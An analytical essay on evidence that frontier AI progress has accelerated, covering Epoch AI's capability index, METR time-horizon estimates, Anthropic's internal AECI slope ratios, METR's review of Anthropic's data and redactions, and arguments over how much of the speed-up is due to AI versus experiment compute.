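A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their predictions. It fitted each curve to the early part of a series, measured its errors on later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first fit used scores up to June 2024. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors on scores up to six months ahead. It then checked whether removing single observations, or a tenth of the days at a time, would change which curve predicted best.

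Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on three of the four measures. Reasoning models started with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. These broad conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

Several of the smoothly steepening curves did nearly as well, so the shape of the acceleration remains unclear. The separate lines also had an advantage that testing on later data cannot remove, because Epoch AI chose its list of curves in 2026, when reasoning models were already known to have been a major advance.

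WeirdML was the exception, with a single straight line predicting best. The short run of early data may explain this, and so may the benchmark's design. Models get few attempts and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI says recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on. If the acceleration came from training on particular kinds of task, it should be weakest on benchmarks unlike those tasks.

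### Reasoning models as the likely cause

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Within a few months, developers were using much more reinforcement learning, and models were writing out long chains of reasoning and using more computing power per answer. Epoch AI cannot separate the effects of these changes because they arrived together. Each could have made models better without making researchers more productive.

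Reasoning models were well ahead of non-reasoning models from the start. In Epoch AI's later scores, the full version of o1 has 142.7 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model released in the same month, has 135.2. Non-reasoning models had been gaining about 6 points a year, so o1 was more than a year ahead of them. A stretched scale could exaggerate that gap but could not reverse the order of the two models.

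The areas that improved fastest also fit this explanation. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Reinforcement learning needs such checks, and companies aimed it at these subjects. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

Reasoning models probably don't explain all of the acceleration, however. Epoch AI's slope of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models depends heavily on GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and kept its record for almost a year. A line fitted to the other nine non-reasoning record-setters, from February 2024 to February 2025, rises by 11 points a year. Reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, so leaving out GPT-4 reduces the ratio between the two slopes from 2.2 to 1.3. Progress in non-reasoning models seems to have sped up in 2024 too, which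 may be why Epoch AI's break falls in April, five months before the first reasoning model. Rivals were catching up with GPT-4 at the time and may also have been using better data and more reinforcement learning.

Either way, the timing test rules out coding agents as the cause, and there is no evidence that other uses of AI, such as filtering data, suddenly doubled the pace of progress in the spring of 2024. The acceleration is real, and it shows that a change in training methods can double the slope of a capability trend without much help from AI.

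### Whether the faster pace is temporary

If reinforcement learning caused the acceleration, the faster pace might not last, because companies cannot keep multiplying their spending on it. The essay *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this reason.

The ECI showed no slowdown up to the summer of 2026. Thirteen reasoning models set records between September 2024 and June 2026, and their scores lie close to a straight line, with typical residuals of about 1.2 points. A line through the first seven, up to October 2025, rises by 13 points a year, and a line through the last six rises by 17. That difference is within the noise, but a return to the old pace of 6 points a year would have been obvious. If progress had slowed to that pace after Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, the record in June 2026 would have been about 156 or 157, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5.

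No model beat that score in July. The best releases of the month, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 161 and 162. A pause that long is normal, since more than three months passed between o1 and the next record.

So the faster pace has lasted well beyond the year or two that a one-off change of method might be expected to take. This is only mild evidence that the pace is permanent, because companies may still have been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning and on computing for each answer. The gains from reinforcement learning may also have begun to fade in 2026, while AI's help with research made up for the loss. The trend line would have stayed straight in that case, and only data on how companies divided their computing could reveal the change.

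The straight line also hides differences between companies. OpenAI set ten of the thirteen records, so the industry's trend was mostly OpenAI's until spring 2026. This supports nostalgebraist's argument that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once, at different times. If the whole industry had doubled its pace twice, the best score would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024.

### Time horizons up to November 2026

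METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated doubling times of 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. METR (2026) revised its task set in January 2026, raising the total from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR extended the series again on 20 November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which reportedly gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

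| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Doublings per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, original tasks | Since 2019 | 6.4 months | 1.9 |
| METR, original tasks | Since 2023 | 5.4 months | 2.2 |
| METR, original tasks | Since 2024 | 3.6 months | 3.4 |
| Greenblatt | 2024 only | 6.1 months | 2.0 |
| Greenblatt | January to August 2025 | 4.4 months | 2.7 |
| METR, January 2026 tasks | Since 2023 | 4.3 months | 2.8 |
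| METR, January 2026 tasks | Since 2024 | 2.9 months | 4.1 |
| METR, November 2026 update | – | 3.6 months | 3.3 |

The new figure lies between METR's two January estimates and matches the one METR got from its original tasks for models since 2024. The time-horizon series therefore shows no second acceleration.

But the trend line would barely show a recent acceleration. If the slope had doubled in the past six months, a line fitted to evenly spaced models since January 2024 would become only about 8% steeper, and the doubling time would fall from, say, 3.9 months to 3.6. Changing the tasks can affect the slope more. In January, the new tasks lowered the time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the slope since 2024 about 23% steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties.

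The long-run doubling time is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting people's failed attempts raised individual horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the trend line up or down without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR had tended to give harder tasks to better engineers, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

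Recent models are the hardest to measure because they saturate the tests. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) had predicted in January that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, but its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress at the latest rate. Because the model could do most of the tasks, its estimate depended on the few very long ones. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

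At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 12 hours in February would have grown to about 75 hours by late November, or nearly two working weeks. Measuring such a model requires tasks that take people weeks, and paying several engineers to attempt each one is slow and expensive. The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review.

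Models did much worse on work that requires judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by how the models did.

These weaknesses matter for self-acceleration because designing an evaluation is itself AI research. Time horizons are measured on automatically scored tasks, the kind of work that reinforcement learning improves most. If researchers still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, a model's usefulness to them could grow much more slowly than its time horizon, so the growth rate of time horizons is not a measure of the growth rate of labour uplift.

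### Signs of a second bend in public models

The best evidence that public models sped up again in 2026 is a single score, Claude Fable 5.2's 174 on the ECI. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes this score as above the trend for reasoning models before Astra, OpenAI's GPT-6 series. Extending the line through the thirteen earlier records gives at most 168 by 11 November, the date of the newsletter, so Fable 5.2 was at least 6 points above the line, or about five months ahead of it.

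Between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2, the record rose by at least 27 points a year, nearly twice the slope since 2024. This rate is very rough because it is based on only two scores. Fable 5's 90% interval is more than 6 points wide, and if Fable 5.2's is similar, the rate could easily be off by 10 points a year in either direction. Epoch AI also recalculates old scores as it adds benchmarks, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score has moved by 2.5 points between versions of the index. The rise above the old trend is probably too large to be measurement error alone, but one model is not enough to tell a steeper slope from a one-time jump. The timing fits either AI's help with research or a better training method.

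Data from OpenAI show a much sharper bend. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 of its base models (models that have been through only the main phase of training). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, in this case code from OpenAI's own codebase, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) report that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

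Reinforcement learning for reasoning comes after the main phase of training, so it cannot directly explain this bend. AI's help with research is unlikely to be the whole cause, because a sevenfold change is far larger than the growth equation predicts for any plausible rise in labour uplift. A new and larger base model is a simpler explanation. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had built its models on GPT-4o for 18 months. Replacing it would have added a backlog of improvements in data, algorithms and computing all at once.

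Capability scores also show no equally large bend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a possible reason, which METR researchers suggested on 5 December. Models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which could explain why OpenAI's perplexity broke its trend while the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, did not. For example, a new base model might predict text much better but benefit less from reasoning at length. METR presents this as a hypothesis. Testing it would require scoring old and new models with the same limit on answer length.

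## The steeper slope at Anthropic in 2026

It is unclear from public scores whether AI progress sped up a second time, but Anthropic also has unpublished scores. The company has tracked its own rate of improvement since April 2026, and in the autumn it let METR examine the data. Anthropic and METR both found that the recent slope was nearly twice as steep as the earlier one. That result depends on a small number of models, and reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to more than 4.

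### Anthropic's own index

The company's measure is the AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) that first appeared in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) Anthropic fitted Epoch AI's statistical model to results from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, while most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks link the two sets of results, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores. Outsiders can apply the same method to public scores but cannot reproduce the AECI itself.

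To measure acceleration, Anthropic takes the highest score each of its models gets at any setting, and keeps only the models that beat every earlier Anthropic model. It then picks one model as the break, fits a line on each side, and calculates the slope ratio.

The newest scores are the least certain. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few of them could measure its ability precisely. Anthropic estimated the error in each score by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contained 95% of the results. The error bar for Mythos Preview was large, but it is probably still too small, because any two of the random selections share most of their benchmarks and so agree more closely than two fresh sets would. If a score behaved like a simple average of benchmark results, this method would capture only half of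 the error that comes from the choice of benchmarks.

Anthropic considers that choice its greatest uncertainty. A different but equally reasonable set of benchmarks could make Mythos Preview's lead look larger or smaller.

### One strong model and a short line

Anthropic tried placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28. The slopes before the break are almost identical, so the difference between the ratios comes from the slopes after it. The data up to Mythos Preview cover 134 days after Opus 4.5 but only 61 after Opus 4.6.

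A slope measured over two months is very sensitive to the last score. If Mythos Preview had scored one point lower, the slope after Opus 4.6 would be 6 points a year lower and the ratio nearly 0.4 lower. With the break at Opus 4.5, the same one-point difference would change the ratio by about 0.15.

Anthropic soon reported that another model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored about 1.0 point above a line through the company's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, which is within the normal scatter. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the same line. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, so Opus 4.7 was about four weeks ahead of the trend and Mythos Preview about five months.

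These figures are enough to reproduce the wide range of ratios. If a later line starts on the old trend at the break and ends at a single model 5.8 points above the old trend, its extra slope is 5.8 points divided by the number of years it covers.

| Time from the break to the new model | Later slope, points a year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 83 | 6.1 |
| 61 days | 48 | 3.6 |
| 134 days | 29 | 2.2 |
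| 1 year | 19 | 1.4 |

The model and its lead are the same in every row, so an analyst will find a dramatic acceleration by putting the break just before a strong model, but a mild one by putting it a year earlier.

Counting only models that set a record makes the problem worse. On the old trend, later models would have needed about five months to overtake Mythos Preview, and until then none of them could pull the slope back down. Opus 4.7, for example, was on the old trend and had no effect on the ratio.

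In April, Anthropic could not tell from the AECI whether the trend had become steeper or there had been a single jump. It acknowledged that it did not know whether later models would continue the new slope. It also found that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method it used.

### Explanations for the jump

Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused the jump. It interviewed the people behind the advances it could identify and found that they had made those advances without significant help from the models available at the time. The company called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave external reviewers more information.

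In the first weeks of internal use, some staff credited Mythos Preview with major discoveries of its own. Anthropic followed up each claim and found that the contribution was real but smaller than people had first thought, or different. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. These contributions were to later models, so they could not have explained Mythos Preview's own score.

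Todd considered four explanations that spring:

- The score could have been a fluke, or Anthropic could have been catching up after a period behind its rivals.
- Anthropic could have raised training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large.
- Models could have started to learn general skills, such as planning and correcting their own errors, that carry over from week-long tasks to month-long ones. Scores on such tasks would then keep accelerating even if research did not.
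- AI could have made Anthropic's researchers productive enough to progress three times as fast.

Todd found the first two most plausible and doubted the last, because the reported gains from Opus 4.6 were too small to have produced such a jump. The result for Opus 4.7 fits the second explanation fairly well. If Mythos Preview was ahead mainly because of its size, a smaller model released soon afterwards should have been close to the old trend line.

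The size of the jump also depends on which trend it is measured against. Mythos Preview's AECI score was five months ahead of Anthropic's own past trend, but when outside analysts converted the score to Epoch AI's scale, they found it roughly on trend. This is probably because the conversion compared Mythos Preview with models from every company, including rivals that had been ahead of Anthropic. Todd first suspected that the two indices emphasised different skills, but a reader pointed out that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, so a difference in benchmarks could not explain the gap.

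Todd had also heard that Anthropic anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make its converted scores too high. Such an error would not affect the slope ratio, because it would shift or stretch the earlier and later scores in the same way.

### The companies' thresholds

The slope ratio matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold for automated research. In the version that applied in April 2026, a model would cross the threshold if it could either replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress by automating research, for example by doubling the pace. By November, the policy measured the doubling against the fastest rate Anthropic had sustained before AI contributed much.

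Anthropic left out acceleration caused by hiring or extra compute because it wants to detect the feedback loop. It uses the slope ratio mainly to rule the loop out. If overall progress has not accelerated, the company reasons, AI cannot have accelerated it. This reasoning works well for a doubling but less well for smaller effects, which can take years to detect or may only offset a slowdown elsewhere.

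If the threshold is exactly a doubling, the choice of baseline can determine whether the later slope of 28.8 points a year meets it. Doubling the older slope of 15.5 gives 31, so 28.8 falls short. Doubling the 13.6 that Anthropic used for Opus 4.7 gives 27.2, so 28.8 would pass, assuming the scale stayed the same between the two calculations.

In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied mostly on its experience using the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four more gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

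The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar than Anthropic's for its most serious level of self-improvement. A model reaches that level if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. A company progressing at twice its old speed would just reach Anthropic's threshold but be less than halfway to OpenAI's. Both companies measure progress against a fixed earlier period, as Anterola and colleagues recommend.

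### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic next commented publicly on its speed in a risk report on 14 August 2026, which covered February to July. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that it was noticeably less confident in that rating. Its confidence fell partly because its best task-based tests no longer showed any limit to what its models could do.

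The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

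METR was right about the wording. No method described so far can distinguish 1.97 from 2, or even from 1.7, so saying that progress is above or below a factor of 2 implies far more precision than the evidence supports. A reader of the public version could easily have thought the factor was 1.3.

The same difference appears in the assessment of risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

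METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous risk report, from February. It accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since. The report had relied on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too vaguely worded, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it, which had become the main question by August.

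### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR then studied the acceleration directly, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for the work for free. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

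METR worked from Anthropic's records of the unreleased models' scores, so it could check how the company had turned those scores into a trend. It did not retest the models and, as Brinsa notes, neither asked for nor received access to them.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement covers well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether the answer is right. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

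The main public evidence is the AECI, which since October 2025 has risen 1.9 times as fast as in the baseline period. The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes uncertainty in each model's score, but not uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the scale.

Those assumptions matter more than the scores. METR tried other analyses, including different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and got ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Few benchmarks are hard enough to separate the latest models, so the result depends on how much harder those few are than the rest. A model that passes them has improved enormously if they are far harder, but only modestly if they are slightly harder. An analyst who assumes they are only slightly harder can find almost no acceleration in the same Anthropic scores.

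News reports simplified METR's comparison. Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's baseline is the average pace over 19 months. If Anthropic was already speeding up towards the end of that period, its pace has less than doubled since the autumn of 2025.

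### What the unreleased models added

METR's most useful data were the scores of models Anthropic had not released. METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. This put released and unreleased models on the same timeline and kept changes in the delay before release from distorting the slope.

Adding these models raised the estimate only a little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, compares METR's 1.9 with the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published in the system card for one of its Haiku models. But the new scores greatly weakened the argument that Mythos Preview was a single jump, with the same pace of progress before and after it. Mowshowitz concedes that someone could still argue this from the public models alone.

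The table shows why a few more months of data helped so much. It compares how far above the old trend Anthropic's best model would be under three accounts, assuming an old slope of 15.3 points a year and a new one of 29, which give METR's ratio of 1.9. In the first, Mythos Preview brings a one-time gain of 5.8 points. In the second, the slope changes in October 2025. In the third, Mythos Preview brings the same gain five months after that date, and progress afterwards is 1.63 times as fast as before.

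| Months after October 2025 | One-time jump | Steeper slope | Jump, then a steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 8 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 13.7 | 11.4 |

When Mythos Preview appeared, all three accounts predicted about the same score. A year after the break, Anthropic's best model would score about 8 points lower under a one-time jump than under a steeper slope. That difference is several times the usual scatter, so scores from the summer and autumn could be strong evidence against a jump alone. The public did not yet have the newest of these models.

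The third account, from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), is much harder to exclude. Dprkay had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's published chart in several ways, and a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep matched the data quite well. After 12 months, it differs from METR's single steeper slope by only 2.3 points in the table, about the size of an ordinary error in a score.

The estimate of Anthropic's current pace depends on which of these two accounts is right. If part of the rise was a one-time jump, the continuing pace is closer to 1.6 times the old one. New models should also take time to affect research. When dprkay placed the change in slope ten weeks after staff first got Mythos Preview, the new slope was 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that the pace has recently reached about twice the old one but was nearer 1.5 times for much of 2026.

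Without the larger Mythos models, dprkay's line for the later period rises by 34.8 points a year, which is steeper than the line for the Mythos models. The two trends cannot both continue for long, because the smaller models would overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may have trained its Opus models on the output of Mythos models, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. In that case, a line fitted to Opus models would overstate the pace Anthropic can sustain.

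The unreleased models are also not fully independent data points. Two of them share dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay thinks they are probably different versions of the same underlying model. At 29 points a year, 1.7 points is three weeks of progress. A second version of a model adds little evidence about a trend, and its errors probably go in the same direction as the first version's. METR's interval does not account for this, so it is probably too narrow.

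The acceleration appears in all of these reanalyses. But dprkay acknowledges that the error bars are large enough that the true scores could lie on a single straight line. The bend would then be the result of noise, though it matches what people already expected to find.

### Why other companies' models lower the estimate

The ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offered two readings of the difference.

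One possibility is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low. Its pace before October 2025 would then have been faster than its own scores suggest, and the later increase in pace smaller. If the later slope is still 29 points a year and is 1.4 times the earlier one, the earlier slope would be about 21 points a year, compared with 15 from Anthropic's models alone.

The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. High scores from other companies would then exaggerate how capable their models were, and the estimate from Anthropic's models alone, 1.9, would probably be better.

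The baseline period may also help explain the gap. It begins in March 2024, a month before the acceleration that Epoch AI found in its public index, so other companies' scores were rising at the new, faster pace for almost the whole period, while Anthropic's were not. Even if every score is accurate, comparing 2026 with a fast period gives a smaller ratio than comparing it with a slow one.

METR says its estimate could be too high if Anthropic was unusually slow before late 2025. The ratio of 1.9 would still describe the company correctly, but part of the rise would be a return to the pace of its rivals. nostalgebraist similarly argues that Anthropic's bend is a delayed version of the 2024 acceleration. The bend also appears in the public ECI, so it is not a product of Anthropic's private benchmarks.

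Catching up can explain how Anthropic drew level with the other companies, but not why it would keep improving faster than them afterwards. According to nostalgebraist's reading of the public scores, it is now doing so. That could be because Anthropic's slope was already a little steeper than OpenAI's before either company sped up, in which case both slopes doubled. More months of data would help, because a company that was only catching up should slow down once it has the lead.

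### What the redactions hide

Readers cannot check most of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's text, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could point out where a redaction affected them. It also published a table of what it had seen but could not describe. According to Bot Mutiny, the table includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

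The loss of the estimates of algorithmic progress probably matters most, because AI research should change algorithmic efficiency first. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. To verify that, an outsider would need the compute figures for each model, which Anthropic has not published.

METR's overall judgement also draws on more than the AECI. Its estimate is about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising. Readers who want to use only the published evidence have the AECI, with its range of 1.1 to 2.9, and the public index. METR said that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Its tentative view that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration requires even more trust.

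Forecasts have the same problem. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that its analysis of particular bottlenecks is redacted, so outsiders can't judge whether METR considered the right ones.

According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. His reason is believable, since a method that doubles a company's pace would be very valuable to a rival. It also means that the better the evidence for a particular cause, the more likely Anthropic is to withhold it.

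Some of the limits came from access rather than redaction. Halfway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on it, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed this, and also that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic also redacted causes that its own researchers proposed. One researcher told METR which explanation of the acceleration they favoured. The published text, as quoted by dprkay, says that it was a factor other than AI, but Anthropic removed the factor's name.

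## How much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI

According to Bot Mutiny, METR guessed that AI is responsible for most of Anthropic's current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. METR also thought that other factors, which are redacted, had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

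Very little of the reasoning behind the 80% is public. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted text, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. In the interviews that remain public, one researcher said that people can now "spam 10 ideas" to see what works, and another said that they are now limited by ideas and compute rather than code. These quotations appear in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the debate.

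METR also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". If the 80% is right, most of it therefore comes from people getting far more done with AI's help.

### What the 80% covers

The estimate applies to the pace in October 2026, not to the whole year since the trend steepened. Tadepalli describes it as 80% of the acceleration over the past year, which is a stronger claim. Suppose AI's share of the extra progress was 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in four successive quarters, while progress stayed equally far above its old pace. AI would then have caused only half of the year's extra progress.

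Lifland and colleagues, forecasters at the AI Futures Project, combine METR's two figures into one. If Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the change, AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74. Subtracting 80% of the increase instead leaves a pace 1.2 times the old one, and 2 divided by 1.2 is 1.67.

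The uncertainty in the total acceleration affects the estimate of AI's contribution more than the choice of arithmetic does. METR also considers totals of 1.3 and 3 times plausible. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 1.2 times for the lower total and 2.4 times for the higher one.

### Tadepalli's case for experiment compute

Barlark reports that METR did not rule out experiment compute as a cause of the acceleration. Tadepalli argues that when a company's researchers become more productive, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments.

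The argument uses Redwood Research's formula, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, they have more ideas to test, so an extra hour of computing is worth K^0.55 times as much. The company should keep adding compute until another hour is worth only what it costs. The value of that hour is also proportional to compute^−0.55, so the company stops when experiment compute has also grown K-fold. Software progress is then K^0.55 × K^0.45, or K, times as fast.

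On a logarithmic scale, labour therefore accounts for 55% of the combined effect and compute for 45%. Applying these shares to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI's direct effect and 36% to experiment compute. The other 20% is unexplained. If the total acceleration is a doubling, the speedup factors for the three parts multiply to 2.

| Cause | Share of the acceleration | Speed-up on its own |
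|---|---|---|
| More productive researchers | 44% | 1.36 times |
| More experiment compute | 36% | 1.28 times |
| Everything else | 20% | 1.15 times |

Compute should also grow K-fold under other formulas, provided that doubling both labour and compute doubles the result and the price of compute stays the same as the company buys more. The value of another chip then depends only on the ratio of labour to compute, so the company adds compute until that ratio returns to its old level.

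The assumption of a constant price is the weak one, because Anthropic has to buy chips in a tight market, or take them from training and paying customers, to run more experiments. The next table shows the split at different costs if researchers become twice as productive. The last column keeps the unexplained part at 20%.

| Cost of extra compute after each doubling | Growth in experiment compute | AI's share of the combined effect | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
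|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.0-fold | 55% | 44% |
| 15% higher | 1.7-fold | 62% | 50% |
| 50% higher | 1.4-fold | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 times as high | 1.2-fold | 81% | 64% |

Tadepalli's main conclusion, that AI's share is below half, therefore fails if the cost of extra compute rises by more than about 15% with each doubling. Such an increase is easy to believe after the rise in chip rents in 2026. METR's 80% is also hard to reach. By Tadepalli's calculation, the cost would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling, and experiment compute would have to account for all the acceleration that AI did not.

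Anthropic might also have been slow to move its compute. This would bring AI's share to 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds that implausible because leading companies think about compute allocation constantly. But Anthropic probably had less than a year to react, since most of the growth in its code output came in 2026. It could have moved existing chips within weeks, but new ones usually have to be ordered well in advance.

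Another objection to the low estimate is that labour might matter much more than the formula assumes. A labour exponent of 0.9 would raise AI's share again. Tadepalli answers that a company should spend on each input in proportion to its exponent, and Epoch AI estimates that staff cost less than research compute. This suggests a labour exponent below 0.55.

The interviews also support Tadepalli on another point. If ideas are of little use without the compute to test them, labour and compute are complements, so a company will add compute even when it is expensive. AI's share then stays under 75% even if the cost of extra compute quadruples with each doubling.

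All of this is an argument from incentives, and no public figures show that Anthropic's experiment compute grew faster than before. The required growth is large. If software supplies two thirds of progress, AI can speed up total progress 1.7 times only if software progress becomes about 2.05 times as fast. Under Tadepalli's rule, experiment compute would then have to reach 2.05 times what it would otherwise have been. Compute that would have tripled in a year would have to grow about sixfold instead.

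METR said it saw no significant bottleneck in experiment compute over the next twelve months. Tadepalli takes this to mean that Anthropic can add more compute, but it could also mean that experiments need less extra compute than the formula implies. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by Anthropic, proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs, and it includes a snapshot of Anthropic's own figures. To test Tadepalli's argument, outsiders would need the compute figures going back to 2025.

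### Whether AI gets credit for the extra chips

Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the effects of extra experiment compute because the compute became worth adding only once AI had made researchers more productive. Counting this way is reasonable and would explain much of the gap between 80% and 44%.

Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity at a company, and the company doubles its experiment compute in response, so software progress also doubles. Without AI, the company would not have added the compute and progress would have stayed at its old speed, so by that comparison AI caused the whole acceleration. With AI but no extra compute, progress would be 1.46 times as fast as before, and with the extra compute but no AI, it would be 1.37 times as fast.

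Whether AI should get credit for the extra compute depends on the question. It should in an account of why Anthropic sped up, but not in a forecast of what would happen if a government froze the supply of chips, or in a measure of self-acceleration that treats purchased compute as investment. Tadepalli argues that if compute accounts for much of the speed-up, the case for regulating research compute is stronger, because a limit would remove a sizable part of the speed-up.

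Even the generous way of counting should include only compute that Anthropic added because of AI's help with research. Anthropic's revenue is growing fast, so it could have bought many more chips for experiments without that help. The formula also has no separate term for the compute that runs the AI agents.

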